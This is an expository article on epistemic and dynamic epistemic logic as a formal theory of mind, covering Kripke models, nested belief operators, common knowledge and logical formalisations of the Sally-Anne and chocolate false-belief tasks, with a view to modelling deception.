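# Nested Belief and Knowledge Operators as a Formal Theory of Mind, and Their Use in Modelling Deception

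## Theory of mind and the logic of knowledge and belief

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to agents, and to use these attributions in reasoning. Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, can express attributions of belief in formulas such as B_a B_b p, which means "a believes that b believes that p". A symbolic agent is a program that stores its beliefs, goals and rules as explicit formulas and draws inferences from them. It can use nested formulas to represent what other agents think, including what they think about it. One application is modelling deception, since a liar wants to change someone else's beliefs and has to keep track of them to do it.

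### Why agents need a theory of mind

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978). They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and inferences about them yield predictions of behaviour. Their chimpanzee Sarah watched short videos of a human actor trying to reach bananas that hung too high or lay too far away. After each video she chose between two photographs, only one of which showed a way to solve the problem, and she was right in 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff concluded that Sarah attributed to the actor a wish for the bananas and knowledge of how to get them. They conceded that the experiment alone could not rule out that she had completed a familiar sequence or picked what she would have done herself. This doubt mostly disappears with a symbolic agent, because a programmer can look up which beliefs it attributes to whom.

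People act on what they believe, so an agent that tracks only the facts will mispredict anyone who is mistaken. The Sally-Anne story tests whether children can predict the actions of someone with a false belief. Helping people is hard for the same reason. Bolander (2016) gives the example of a hospital robot called TUG. A member of staff, busy on the phone, threatened to kick it in the camera if it announced its arrival once more. Verbrugge (2009), in *Logic and Social Cognition*, describes a rescue mission in which a software agent relies on an action that its teammate never takes. Deception demands more, because the deceiver has to work out what the hearer believes now, what the hearer would believe after a given remark, and whether the hearer would suspect the speaker. Such a suspicion is a belief about the deceiver's own beliefs, so representing it takes nested operators.

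### Knowledge and belief as truth in possible worlds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) dates the formal study of the subject to G. H. von Wright's work in 1951, and names Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) as its foundational text. Hintikka proposed that an attitude divides the possible worlds into those that fit it and those that do not. An agent knows that there is a hen in the yard if there is a hen in the yard in every world that fits the agent's information.

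The formal language starts from atomic propositions p, q and so on, and combines them with ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and") and → ("if … then"). For each agent i, it also has the operators K_i and B_i, where K_i φ means that i knows φ and B_i φ means that i believes φ. Here φ can be any formula, including one that already contains K or B, so the operators can be nested.

Formulas get their truth values from a Kripke model, which has three parts: a set of possible worlds, a set of arrows for each agent, and a list of the atomic propositions true at each world. An arrow for agent i from world w to world v means that in w, agent i considers v possible. The truth conditions are then short:

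- p is true at w if the list for w includes p.
- ¬φ is true at w if φ is not true there, and φ ∧ ψ is true at w if both φ and ψ are.
- B_i φ is true at w if φ is true at every world to which i's arrows lead from w.

K_i φ has the same condition as B_i φ, with a separate set of arrows for knowledge.

A model with two worlds is enough to show this. Let p mean that the shop is open. The shop is open, and Ann (a) has just seen that it is. Bob (b) believes that it is shut and assumes that Ann believes so too.

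| World | p | Ann's belief arrow | Bob's belief arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| w (the actual world) | true | to w | to v |
| v | false | to v | to v |

B_a p is true at w because Ann's only arrow from w leads back to w, where p is true. Evaluating B_a B_b p at w means following Ann's arrow and then Bob's. Ann's arrow stays at w, so B_a B_b p is true there exactly when B_b p is. Bob's arrow leads from w to v, where p is false, so both formulas are false at w. The same two steps show that B_a B_b ¬p is true at w, which means Ann correctly believes that Bob thinks the shop is shut.

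To find what Bob believes about Ann's beliefs, we follow his arrow first and then hers. His arrow leads to v, and hers leads from v back to v, where p is false, so B_b B_a ¬p is true. Bob is wrong about both the shop and what Ann believes. The two worlds and four arrows determine whether any nested formula about p is true for Ann and Bob, however long it is.

### The axioms S5 and KD45

The definitions so far allow an agent to "know" something false or believe a contradiction. Axioms exclude such cases. Each axiom in the table below, except K, corresponds to a condition on the arrows. The symbol □_i stands for K_i or B_i.

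| Axiom | Formula | In words | Condition on the arrows | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | □_i(φ → ψ) → (□_i φ → □_i ψ) | The agent draws the consequences of what it knows or believes | none | both |
| T | K_i φ → φ | What the agent knows is true | every world has an arrow to itself | knowledge |
| D | B_i φ → ¬B_i ¬φ | The agent does not believe both a thing and its opposite | every world has at least one arrow out | belief |
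| 4 | □_i φ → □_i □_i φ | The agent is aware of what it knows or believes | two arrows in a row imply a direct one | both |
| 5 | ¬□_i φ → □_i ¬□_i φ | The agent is aware of what it does not know or believe | two worlds reached from the same world have arrows to each other | both |

Logicians call the system for knowledge S5 (K, T, 4 and 5) and the system for belief KD45, which replaces T with D. In S5 the conditions divide the worlds into groups whose members the agent cannot tell apart. Both systems include a rule by which agents know or believe every logical truth, an idealisation called logical omniscience.

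S5 is more a convenient standard than a settled account of knowledge. Hintikka rejected axiom 5 for knowledge. He held that an agent now considers possible a situation in which they have learned more, but that once they have learned more, they no longer consider the present situation possible, so the arrows run only one way. The textbook chapter *Epistemic logic* (2009) therefore presents his logic of knowledge as S4, which drops axiom 5. Axiom 4 has critics too, and Verbrugge adds psychological evidence that people learn to recognise the well-formed strings of an artificial language without being able to state the rule they have learned. Solaki and Velázquez-Quesada, in *Towards a logical formalisation of Theory of Mind*, question for similar reasons whether epistemic logic can model the reasoning of real agents. These objections are weaker for a program that can search its own store of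 formulas.

A logic of knowledge alone cannot describe deception because of axiom T. If Bob knew that the shop was shut, it would be shut. Since it is open, K_b ¬p is false at w in every model that satisfies T. T would give Bob an arrow from w to itself, and p is true at w, so he could not know ¬p there. With K alone, a deceiver could at most leave Bob ignorant of p (¬K_b p). Van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015), in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, meet this problem in an example where m means that a dinner will take place. Bob's roommate Charlie might want to be sure that Bob thinks the dinner is off. They first write Charlie's goal as K_c K_b ¬m and then replace it with K_c B_b ¬m, "Charlie knows that Bob believes there is no dinner", which uses K for Charlie and B for Bob.

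When the two operators are combined, adding the principle that an agent believes whatever it knows (K_i φ → B_i φ) means that anyone who believes he knows something really does know it. Suppose Bob believes he knows φ but does not. By axiom 5 for knowledge, he knows that he does not know φ, so by the added principle he also believes that he does not know it. He then believes both that he knows φ and that he does not, which contradicts axiom D. This is a problem for a theory of deception, because a good lie often leaves the hearer sure that he knows. One remedy is to restrict the added principle to formulas without operators, which blocks the step from "he knows that he does not know" to "he believes that he does not know".

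### Nesting and the order of theory of mind

The modal depth of a formula is the largest number of operators nested inside one another. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues define it step by step: an atomic proposition has depth 0, negation leaves the depth unchanged, a conjunction takes the greater depth of its two parts, and each operator adds 1 to the depth of the formula it applies to. B_a(q ∧ B_b p) therefore has depth 2, while B_a q ∧ B_b p has depth 1.

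The order of theory of mind is the number of attributions a reasoner makes to other agents. B_i p is zero-order for i, because it concerns only the world. B_i B_j p is first-order. B_i B_j B_i p, which means that i believes that j believes that i believes p, is second-order.

Verbrugge illustrates the orders of theory of mind with a card game that the logician Johan van Benthem played with children in an Amsterdam science museum. Ann, Bob and Carol each held one card, red, white or blue, and saw only their own. Ann asked Bob whether he had the red one. Bob, who held blue, could reason that Ann did not know whether he had red, so she did not hold it herself. She therefore had white, and Carol had red. Bob's reasoning was first-order because it required only one attribution, to Ann. A child in the audience who thought "Bob knows that Carol doesn't know his card" would have been using second-order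 reasoning, with one attribution inside another. Children of eight to ten often have great difficulty with second-order reasoning in games. The formal language allows unlimited nesting, but Premack and Woodruff put the human limit at about four embedded steps.

First-order attributions can also be crude. In *My beliefs about your beliefs*, van Ditmarsch and Labuschagne (2007) used a logic with degrees of belief to model agents who assume that others partly share their beliefs. They drew on the psychological literature on theory of mind to motivate such cases.

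When an agent reflects on itself, depth can increase without order increasing. B_i B_i p has depth 2, but in KD45 it is equivalent to B_i p. One direction is axiom 4: if i believes p, then i believes that i believes it. For the other direction, suppose that i believes that i believes p, but does not in fact believe p. By axiom 5, i also believes that i does not believe p. These beliefs contradict each other, which D rules out, so i does believe p. As *Reasoning Under the Principle of Maximum Entropy for Modal Logics* (2013) notes, with a single agent every formula of KD45 or S5 has an equivalent of depth one. Repetition inside a longer formula collapses too, so B_i B_j B_j p has depth 3 but is still first-order. Nested operators for different agents do not collapse in this way. In the shop example, B_a p is true while B_a B_b p is false.

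Authors count orders differently, so a "second-order" result in one paper can be "first-order" in another. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that act in simulated environments, uses the convention given here, in which K_a K_b p has depth 2 and is first-order. Verbrugge calls "Bob knows that Alice knows p" second-order, and she includes reasoning about oneself. *OmniToM* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models extract beliefs from stories, assigns order 0 to facts about the world, order 1 to a character's beliefs about the world and order 2 to beliefs about another character's beliefs. *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026) likewise assigns order k to a question with k nested operators. Most of the disagreement is about whose attributions to count. A reader who thinks "Anne thinks that Bob thinks the ball is in the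 box" makes two attributions, one to Anne and one to Bob, while Anne makes only the one to Bob.

### What everyone knows and what is common knowledge

"Everyone in group G knows φ", written E_G φ, is the conjunction of the individual statements, so for Ann and Bob it is K_a φ ∧ K_b φ. Common knowledge, written C_G φ, is much stronger. It requires that everyone in G knows φ, that everyone in G knows that everyone in G knows φ, and so on without end.

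Van Ditmarsch and colleagues use an e-mail to show that two people can both know a fact without one knowing that the other knows it. Ann writes to Bob that they are meeting for dinner (m), and Bob reads the message. Both now know m, and Bob knows that Ann knows it. But Ann cannot tell whether Bob has read the e-mail, so K_a K_b m is false. The situation fits a three-world model from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In world 1 the dinner is on and Bob has read the e-mail. In world 2 the dinner is on and he has not. In world 3 there is no dinner. Ann cannot tell world 1 from world 2, and Bob cannot tell world 2 from world 3. Worlds 1 and 2 differ only in what Bob knows, which is why models with several agents often need more than one world with the same basic facts.

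C_G φ is true at a world if φ is true at every world that can be reached from it by a chain of arrows, which may belong to different members of the group. From world 1, Ann's arrow leads to world 2, and from there Bob's leads to world 3, where m is false. The dinner is therefore not common knowledge, although both of them know about it. If Bob replies, he cannot tell whether Ann has read the reply, so he does not know whether she knows that he knows about the dinner. A phone call can produce common knowledge, but Verbrugge points out that no exchange over an unreliable channel can.

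No finite nesting of K operators can express common knowledge. The truth of a formula of depth d depends only on worlds within d arrows of the starting point, and a world that rules out common knowledge may lie further away, so logicians add C_G as a separate operator. A deceiver can exploit the gap between finitely nested knowledge and common knowledge. After Ann's first e-mail, Bob can still claim that he never read it, and nothing Ann knows contradicts him, but he could not deny hearing what she told him in a phone call.

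## Modelling false-belief tasks step by step

A Kripke model describes what agents believe at one moment. Bob's mistake about the shop was written into the model, but in real life a false belief comes from what someone saw and what they missed. To predict such mistakes, an agent has to work them out from the events. Psychologists use false-belief tasks to test whether children can do this, and logicians use the same tasks to test their formal systems.

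### The Sally-Anne task

A child watches a scene with two dolls. Sally puts a marble into a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. Most children over four give this answer. Younger children tend to say "in the box", where they know the marble is. Sally's belief must be false, because otherwise a child could pass by reporting where the marble is.

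The result is robust. Braüner (2014), in *Hybrid-Logical Reasoning in the Smarties and Sally-Anne Tasks*, cites a meta-analysis of 178 studies with more than 4,000 children, which found the same pattern across countries and task variants. Autistic children usually pass later. The threshold of four years is less firm. Solaki and Velázquez-Quesada cite a 2016 experiment in which children aged two and a half passed when the task demanded less processing.

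### Event models and product update

Dynamic epistemic logic (DEL) extends epistemic logic with operations that describe how events change what agents know and believe. Bolander (2014), in *Seeing is Believing*, used it to formalise the Sally-Anne task, aiming to help artificial agents reason about such situations. He required the formalism to be robust and faithful. It is robust if it handles as many false-belief tasks as possible, with no limit on the order of belief attribution. It is faithful if each action in the story corresponds to an action in the formalism that can be found without ingenuity.

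An event model looks like a Kripke model with events in place of worlds. It consists of:

- a finite set of events, one of which is the event that actually happens;
- a precondition for each event, which is a formula that must be true for the event to happen;
- a postcondition for each event, which lists the atomic propositions that the event makes true or false;
- arrows for each agent, where an arrow for i from event e to event f means that when e happens, i considers it possible that f is happening.

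Product update combines a Kripke model with an event model and gives the Kripke model that describes the situation afterwards:

1. Pair each world w with each event e whose precondition is true at w. These pairs (w, e) are the new worlds.
2. Give (w, e) the same facts as w, except where the postcondition of e changes them.
3. Draw an arrow for agent i from (w, e) to (v, f) exactly when i has an arrow from w to v and an arrow from e to f.

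The new actual world is the pair of the old actual world and the actual event. The rule for arrows reflects the idea that an agent considers a new situation possible if it considered the old situation possible and thinks the event may have taken place.

### How Sally comes to have a false belief

Let *basket* mean that the marble is in the basket, *box* that it is in the box, and *present* that Sally is in the room. Bolander represents the opening scene as a Kripke model and each later step as an event model whose events have no preconditions.

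- **Opening scene.** Sally is in the room, holding the marble. There is one world, at which *present* is true, and both agents' arrows lead from it to itself.
- **Sally puts the marble into the basket.** There is one event, with the postcondition *basket*. Both agents' arrows lead from the event to itself, so both notice it. The result is one world, at which *present* and *basket* are true.
- **Sally leaves.** There is again one event that both notice, with the postcondition ¬*present*. At the one remaining world, only *basket* is true.
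- **Anne moves the marble.** This takes two events. The actual one, *move*, has the postcondition ¬*basket* ∧ *box*. The other, *nothing*, changes no facts. Anne's arrow leads from *move* to *move*. Sally's leads from *move* to *nothing*, because she believes that nothing is happening. From *nothing*, both arrows lead back to *nothing*.
- **Sally returns.** One event, which both notice, makes *present* true again.

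The belief changes when Anne moves the marble. Call the single world before the move w. Both events can happen at w, so the new model has two worlds, (w, *move*) and (w, *nothing*). At (w, *move*) the postcondition has put the marble in the box, while at (w, *nothing*) it is still in the basket. Sally had an arrow from w to w, and she has one from *move* to *nothing*, so she gets an arrow from (w, *move*) to (w, *nothing*). The other arrows follow in the same way. Sally's return then makes *present* true at both worlds and leaves the arrows as they are:

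| World | Where the marble is | Anne's belief arrow | Sally's belief arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| (w, *move*), the actual world | box | to itself | to (w, *nothing*) |
| (w, *nothing*) | basket | to itself | to itself |

In the actual world, the marble is in the box, but B_S *basket* is true because Sally's only arrow from that world leads to one where the marble is in the basket. A program that has computed this model can answer the experimenter's question correctly.

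The arrows form the same pattern as in the shop example, with Sally in Bob's place, but this time the update rule produces them. B_A B_S *basket* is true, so Anne is aware of Sally's mistake. B_S B_A *basket* is also true, so Sally assumes that Anne agrees with her. Until Anne moved the marble, every arrow led from a world to itself, and all beliefs were true. Afterwards Sally has no arrow from the actual world to itself, so axiom T fails for her.

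### What happens if Sally stays in the room

Bolander then shows that this formalisation gives the wrong answer for a shorter story, in which Sally stays and watches Anne move the marble. In the original story, Sally's leaving only made *present* false, and her return only made it true again, so dropping both steps leads to the same final model. B_S *basket* is still true in that model, although Sally saw the marble go into the box.

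The formalisation is not faithful either, because of its event model for the move. In the story, Anne just moves the marble to the box, but the event model adds that Sally doesn't notice. The modeller had already worked out what Sally would miss, which is most of what the task is supposed to test.

Bolander fixes this by letting the current state determine who observes an event. In an edge-conditioned event model, each arrow between events has a formula as its condition. After product update, agent i has an arrow from (w, e) to (v, f) exactly when i has an arrow from w to v and the condition on i's arrow from e to f is true at w. In the event model for Anne's move, Sally has an arrow from *move* to itself with the condition *present* and an arrow from *move* to *nothing* with the condition ¬*present*.

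Being in the room is only one way to observe something, so Bolander replaces *present* with observability propositions. For each pair of agents, sees(i, j) means that i observes what j does. He then defines two general actions:

- do(i, φ): agent i makes φ true. Agent i and everyone who sees i observe this, and all others believe that nothing is happening.
- oc(φ): the facts about who sees whom change as φ specifies. The agents who start or stop seeing someone observe the change, and so does anyone who sees at least one of them. All others believe that nothing is happening.

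The whole Sally-Anne story now takes four actions:

1. do(S, *basket*)
2. oc(¬sees(S, A) ∧ ¬sees(A, S))
3. do(A, ¬*basket* ∧ *box*)
4. oc(sees(S, A) ∧ sees(A, S))

The result is B_S *basket*, as before. If Sally stays, the second and fourth actions do not occur and the result is B_S *box*, which is correct.

Conditions on arrows also make event models smaller. The general actions have two events each, whereas Bolander calculates that standard event models for the same actions would need 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 events for n agents, or 513 for ten agents.

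### The chocolate task

In the chocolate task, John and Mary are in a room with a chocolate bar. John puts the chocolate into a drawer and leaves. Through the window, he then sees Mary move it to a box, but she doesn't notice him. The child is asked where Mary believes that John believes the chocolate is, and the correct answer is the drawer. The task is second-order because the child has to attribute to Mary a belief about John's belief. A program passes if it derives B_M B_J *drawer*.

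Bolander formalises the story with the same two kinds of action:

1. do(J, *drawer*)
2. oc(¬sees(J, M) ∧ ¬sees(M, J))
3. oc(sees(J, M))
4. do(M, ¬*drawer* ∧ *box*)

Both characters observe the first two actions, which leave a single world where the chocolate is in the drawer and neither sees the other. Only John observes the third action, since Mary does not see him, so the model now has two worlds. In the actual world, w0, John sees Mary, and his arrow leads from w0 to itself. Mary's arrow leads from w0 to w1, where John does not see Mary. At w1 both arrows lead back to w1.

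Then Mary moves the chocolate. The event model again contains *move* and *nothing*. Mary always observes her own action. John's arrow from *move* leads to *move* at worlds where sees(J, M) is true, and to *nothing* at worlds where it is false. Two worlds and two events give four pairs. No chain of arrows leads from the actual world to (w0, *nothing*), so we can ignore it. Three worlds remain:

| World | Where the chocolate is | Does John see Mary? | John's belief arrow | Mary's belief arrow |
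|---|---|---|---|---|
| (w0, *move*), the actual world | box | yes | to itself | to (w1, *move*) |
| (w1, *move*) | box | no | to (w1, *nothing*) | to itself |
| (w1, *nothing*) | drawer | no | to itself | to itself |

To evaluate B_M B_J *drawer*, we follow Mary's arrow from the actual world to (w1, *move*) and then John's to (w1, *nothing*). The chocolate is in the drawer there, so the formula is true. John's actual belief is correct, since B_J *box* is true at the actual world. B_J B_M B_J *drawer* is also true: John is aware that Mary is wrong about what he believes. He could exploit this by pretending not to know that the chocolate is in the box.

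Mary's last action shows why the conditions on arrows matter. Bolander proves that no standard event model with only two events gives this result. The chocolate is in the box at both (w0, *move*) and (w1, *move*), so both worlds must come from the event *move*. John has an arrow from (w0, *move*) to itself, which requires an unconditional arrow for him from *move* to *move*. But that would also give him an arrow from (w1, *move*) to itself, and Mary would then no longer be sure that he had missed the move. The smallest standard event model that works has three events, and their arrows already have the pattern of the final model, so a modeller would have to solve the task before formalising it.

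A person still has to translate the story into do and oc. Bolander expects the method to work at every order but does not prove it. Some well-known tasks also involve untrue statements, which his two actions cannot express. For those he suggests plausibility models, in which agents rank possible worlds and can revise their beliefs. He also suggests that a planning program could look for actions that produce a false belief, such as Anne asking Sally to step outside so that Anne can move the marble. Researchers have since built a robot that uses this formalism.

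### Closed-world reasoning and proofs from Sally's point of view

Stenning and van Lambalgen gave an earlier logical analysis of the Sally-Anne task in *Human Reasoning and Cognitive Science* (2008). They used closed-world reasoning, in which a logic program treats any statement it cannot derive as false. They combined this with a principle of inertia, under which a belief persists unless the agent comes to believe that something has happened to make it false. Sally saw the marble in the basket. The program cannot derive that she believes anyone moved it, so it concludes that she does not believe this, and by inertia she still believes that the marble is in the basket. If we add that Sally was peeking, the program no longer derives that conclusion.

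Braüner connects this choice of logic with Stenning and van Lambalgen's view that, in autism, difficulties in planning and controlling actions are more fundamental than a lack of theory of mind. Braüner himself starts from the theory-of-mind account, so he wanted a logic that makes the shift to another person's perspective explicit. He used hybrid logic, which has names for the points of a model. Here the points are people, and @_s φ means that φ is true from Sally's point of view. A rule called Term lets a reasoner temporarily adopt Sally's point of view, draw conclusions there and bring the result back.

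Call the child who takes the test Peter. Sally leaves at time t0, Anne moves the marble at t1, and Peter answers at t2, when Sally has returned. Having adopted Sally's point of view, he reasons as follows:

1. Sally saw that the marble was in the basket at t0, so she believes that it was there at t0.
2. She saw that nobody moved it at t0, so she does not believe that anybody did.
3. By inertia, she believes that it was in the basket at t1.
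4. She did not see anybody move it at t1, so she does not believe that anybody did.
5. By inertia, she believes that it is in the basket at t2.

The Term rule then returns Peter to his own point of view, where he concludes that Sally believes the marble is in the basket. The marble's actual location does not appear in the proof. The fourth step depends on an assumption Braüner adds for this story, that Sally could only have come to believe the marble was moved by seeing it happen. Closed-world reasoning achieves the same effect without a separate assumption.

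The method can also show that two tasks share a logical structure. In the Smarties task, a child finds out that a Smarties tube contains pencils. In one version the experimenter asks what the child's mother would think is inside, and in another what the child thought before the tube was opened. Braüner's proof is the same for both, except that a name stands for the mother in one and for an earlier time in the other.

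### The first-order proof inside the second-order proof

In a second-order version of the Sally-Anne task, Sally secretly watches through the keyhole, and the child has to say where Anne thinks Sally will look. Braüner, Blackburn and Polyanskaya (2016) found in *Second-order false-belief tasks* that Anne reasons about Sally just as Peter did in the first-order task. Their proof for the second-order task therefore contains the whole first-order proof as Anne's reasoning.

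To conclude that Anne still believes that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket, Peter has to understand that Anne takes Sally to have missed the move, and that Anne herself applies the principle of inertia to Sally. It is not enough for him to reason that Anne's belief persists because she learned nothing to the contrary. Anne saw the marble move, so Peter needs a reason to think that what she saw did not change her belief about what Sally thinks.

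Fitting the inner proof into the outer one requires the rule that agents believe whatever follows from their beliefs, as in KD45. The first-order proof did not use this rule. With it, Peter can move from "it follows that Sally believes the marble is in the basket" to "Anne believes that Sally believes the marble is in the basket".

Braüner and colleagues use this finding in a debate among psychologists about why children usually pass second-order tasks from about the age of six. One view is that children simply have more memory and processing capacity by then, and the other is that they have undergone a conceptual change. Braüner and colleagues favour the second view, because their proof requires children to treat beliefs as objects that they can embed in one another and reason with. They also suspect that a child who has learned the rule has nothing further to learn for third and higher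 orders, apart from coping with the extra load. *Formal semantics for the Sally-Anne tasks* (Braüner and Blackburn, 2018) supports the second view by comparing the logic each proof needs. In the first-order proof, "believes that the marble is in the basket" can be a single unanalysed symbol attached to a person, so propositional logic with names for people is enough. The second-order proof needs a belief operator with possible-worlds semantics.

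This is weak evidence for conceptual change because it depends on the choice of formalism. Bolander's system models both tasks with the same two kinds of action and the same update rule, and adds nothing new for the second-order task. The age gap is consistent with either view. Studies of autistic children do not settle the matter either. In 2016 Braüner and colleagues wrote that these children tend to pass second-order tasks late, if at all. Two years later Braüner and Blackburn described the results as mixed, with most studies finding no difference from comparable typically developing children.

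A comparison of the four best-known second-order tasks is more directly relevant to deception. Braüner and colleagues sort them by whether the world changes or only someone's belief about it, and by whether the story involves deception:

| Task | What changes | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ice-cream | the world | no |
| Bake-sale | only a belief | no |
| Second-order Sally-Anne | the world | yes |
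| Puppy | only a belief | yes |

In all four tasks, one character attributes to another a belief that the first knows is false. Anne, for example, knows that the marble is not in the basket and thinks that Sally believes it is. A successful deceiver is in the same position, though some of the tasks involve no deception.

### Simpler models and explicit inferences

Solaki and Velázquez-Quesada doubt that people mentally store anything like a full Kripke model. Looking up a nested belief in such a model is easy, but only because the model already contains every possibility that anyone considers, including possibilities inside other people's beliefs. Solaki and Velázquez-Quesada's own system instead stores a sequence of states, each of which records only where the objects are and who sees whom and what. It works out a belief only when someone asks about it.

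The system works out where Mary believes John believes the chocolate is by searching back from the latest state to the most recent one in which Mary saw John and John saw the chocolate. That was just before he left, when the chocolate was in the drawer. For Sally's belief about the marble, it searches back to the last state in which she saw the marble. If no suitable state exists, the system attributes no belief. This method builds in inertia, because agents assume that things have stayed as they last saw them.

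In this system, answering a question about nested beliefs may require holding several past states in memory, which could explain why people find such beliefs hard. But the system is less expressive than DEL. It can represent only beliefs that come from seeing, and Solaki and Velázquez-Quesada say that lies and misinformation would require different states for different agents at the same moment.

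Costantini (2021), in *Epistemic logics for modeling group dynamics of cooperative agents*, models the effort of drawing conclusions. Her logic separates an agent's beliefs in working memory from its background knowledge. The background knowledge satisfies S5, but a conclusion becomes an explicit belief only when the agent performs an inferential action, such as retrieving from background knowledge that φ implies ψ. Each inference takes effort, which group members can share. This avoids logical omniscience for explicit beliefs. The logic is not yet a rival treatment of Sally-Anne, because Costantini describes theory of mind as a long-term goal. Her groups are also cooperative, and all members see each other's inferences, which makes a secret move hard to model.

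### What a correct answer shows

Proofs, logic programs, Kripke models and lists of past states all yield the answer "in the basket", so we cannot tell from the answer alone which of them resembles human thought. Braüner's proofs fit the psychological theory that people reason by applying mental rules of inference, a theory for which he cites experimental support. In *Recursive belief manipulation and second-order false-beliefs*, Braüner, Blackburn and Polyanskaya (2016) classify Bolander's approach as closer to the rival theory that people construct mental models of a situation.

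A successful formalisation shows that a program can derive the right belief from a particular set of premises, and it makes those premises explicit. This is enough for building a symbolic agent, and Bolander does not claim more. He says he is not concerned with whether his system solves the task the way people do.

Claims about people need a different kind of evidence, such as error patterns and reaction times. Braüner proposes testing the prediction that people should do about equally well on two tasks with the same logical structure. He also cites a result that counts against a simple version of this idea. People do better at Marble Drop, a game with a concrete physical setting, than at an abstract game that is equivalent to it in game theory, so logical structure cannot be the only thing that makes a task hard.

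### Where beliefs come from and whom agents trust

In the formalisations by Bolander, Braüner, and Solaki and Velázquez-Quesada, Sally learns about the marble only by seeing it. People also rely on what others tell them, and a lie works only on someone who trusts the liar. Gurney and Marsella (2026), in *The Theory of Mind Utility*, object that formal accounts generally take beliefs as given without explaining how people form them. They argue that DEL in particular has epistemic states as primitive features of its models. They grant that DEL represents the order of events well, but its standard announcements are truthful and public, and it has no built-in way to give one source more credibility than another.

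In one example, a bag of popcorn has a label that reads "chocolate". A friend Sam trusts has told her that the bag contains popcorn and that she should ignore the label. Sam then reads the label. She should still believe that the bag contains popcorn, and a model of her beliefs has to explain why she believes her friend over the label.

The Theory of Mind Utility represents Sam's situation as a graph that includes an ordered history of the information she has encountered and links that record her trust in its sources. The procedure generates candidate accounts of what she believes, scores how well each fits her behaviour and history, and selects the best. In a simulation, it attributed the popcorn belief to Sam with a confidence of 0.94. When Gurney and Marsella removed both the trust link and the effect of the friend's advice to ignore the label, it attributed the chocolate belief instead,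 with a confidence of 0.75. Keeping either feature was enough to get the right answer. They chose the numbers by hand, including a trust value of 0.90 for the friend, so the simulation shows that the theory is consistent and can run, but does not show that people reason this way. The simulation also did not test the part of the theory that concerns the order in which Sam received the information, because the scores ignored it.

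Bolander's formalisation answers part of the objection. It derives Sally's false belief from what happened and who saw it, so only the beliefs in the opening scene are primitive. The Theory of Mind Utility likewise takes the information history as given. Announcements in DEL need not be public. Bolander notes that moving φ from the postcondition of do(i, φ) to its precondition turns the action into an announcement, and only agents who see the speaker would then receive it. Gurney and Marsella concede that plausibility models can represent trust. Sam would rank the worlds with popcorn above those with chocolate, although a ranking is coarser than a numerical degree of trust.

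The objection still partly holds, because product update returns a new model without recording how it came about. If Sam later discovers that her friend often lies, she would want to reconsider whatever she believes on the friend's word alone, but a Kripke model does not record which beliefs those are. A modeller would have to add propositions about who told her what, or keep the earlier states, as Solaki and Velázquez-Quesada do.

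## How truthful and lying announcements change nested beliefs

Sally had a false belief because she was out of the room. A liar can give someone the same kind of false belief by speaking to them directly. In DEL, such a remark is an announcement, an event that communicates a formula to its hearers. The simplest kind is true and public, meaning that everyone hears it and it is common knowledge that everyone does.

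### Announcements that delete worlds

The logic of truthful public announcements goes back to a 1989 paper by Jan Plaza. An announcement of φ deletes every world where φ is false, along with the arrows to and from it. Suppose a shop is open, but Bob does not know whether it is. His model has a world w where p ("the shop is open") is true and a world v where p is false, with arrows from each world to both. Announcing p deletes v and leaves only the arrow from w to itself, so Bob now knows p.

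The formula [!φ]ψ means that ψ is true after a truthful public announcement of φ. It counts as true if φ is false, because then nobody can announce φ truthfully. Knowledge after an announcement obeys the following axiom, in which ↔ means "exactly when":

[!φ]K_i ψ ↔ (φ → K_i [!φ]ψ)

In words, if φ is true, agent i will know ψ after the announcement exactly when i already knows that ψ would hold after it. This reduction axiom moves the announcement inside the knowledge operator, and similar axioms move it past ¬ and ∧ until it applies only to atomic propositions. For an atomic proposition p, [!φ]p is equivalent to φ → p, because announcements don't change facts.

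A program can therefore rewrite any question about what agents will know after an announcement as a question about what they know now. For example, [!p]K_b p becomes p → K_b [!p]p and then p → K_b(p → p). This last formula is true in every model, so Bob knows that the shop is open after a truthful public announcement that it is.

### The muddy children

Three children, a, b and c, have mud on their foreheads. Each sees the other two foreheads but not their own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy. He then asks those who know whether they are muddy to step forward, and he repeats the request until someone does. Nobody moves at the first or second request, and all three step forward at the third.

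The model has eight worlds, one for each combination of muddy and clean foreheads. In world 110, children a and b are muddy and c is clean. A child cannot tell apart two worlds that differ only in that child's own forehead. Nobody stepping forward works like a public announcement that no child knows whether their own forehead is muddy. The announced formula is the conjunction (∧) of ¬(K_a m_a ∨ K_a ¬m_a) and the corresponding formulas for b and c, where m_a means "a is muddy" and ∨ means "or".

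| Event | Worlds that disappear | Worlds that remain |
|---|---|---|
| The father says that at least one child is muddy | 000 | the other seven |
| First request: nobody steps forward | 100, 010, 001 | 110, 101, 011, 111 |
| Second request: nobody steps forward | 110, 101, 011 | 111 |
| Third request: all three step forward | none | 111 |

World 100 is ruled out after the first request because a would have seen two clean foreheads there and stepped forward. World 110 is ruled out after the second. There, a would have considered only 110 and 010 possible, and 010 had already been ruled out, so a would have known that 110 was the actual world and stepped forward.

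The father's opening remark changes the children's nested knowledge, even though each child can see two muddy foreheads and so already knows that at least one child is muddy. Before he speaks, a knows that b knows this, but a does not know that b knows that c knows it. In 111, a considers 011 possible; in 011, b considers 001 possible; and in 001, c considers 000 possible. The remark makes it common knowledge that at least one child is muddy, and without it no child would ever step forward.

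### Moore sentences

"None of us knows" is still true after the first request. After the second request it becomes false because the children have learned that it was true. The simplest sentence that a truthful announcement can make false is p ∧ ¬K_b p, "the shop is open and Bob does not know it". Announcing it deletes v, so Bob learns that the shop is open, which makes the second half of the sentence false.

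Such sentences are named after the philosopher G. E. Moore, who in 1942 discussed the absurdity of saying "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did". In *True Lies*, Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang (2018) call a formula self-refuting if announcing it truthfully always makes it false, and successful if it always stays true. Every formula without belief or knowledge operators is successful. Logicians can describe the form of all successful and self-refuting formulas for a single agent, but not for several.

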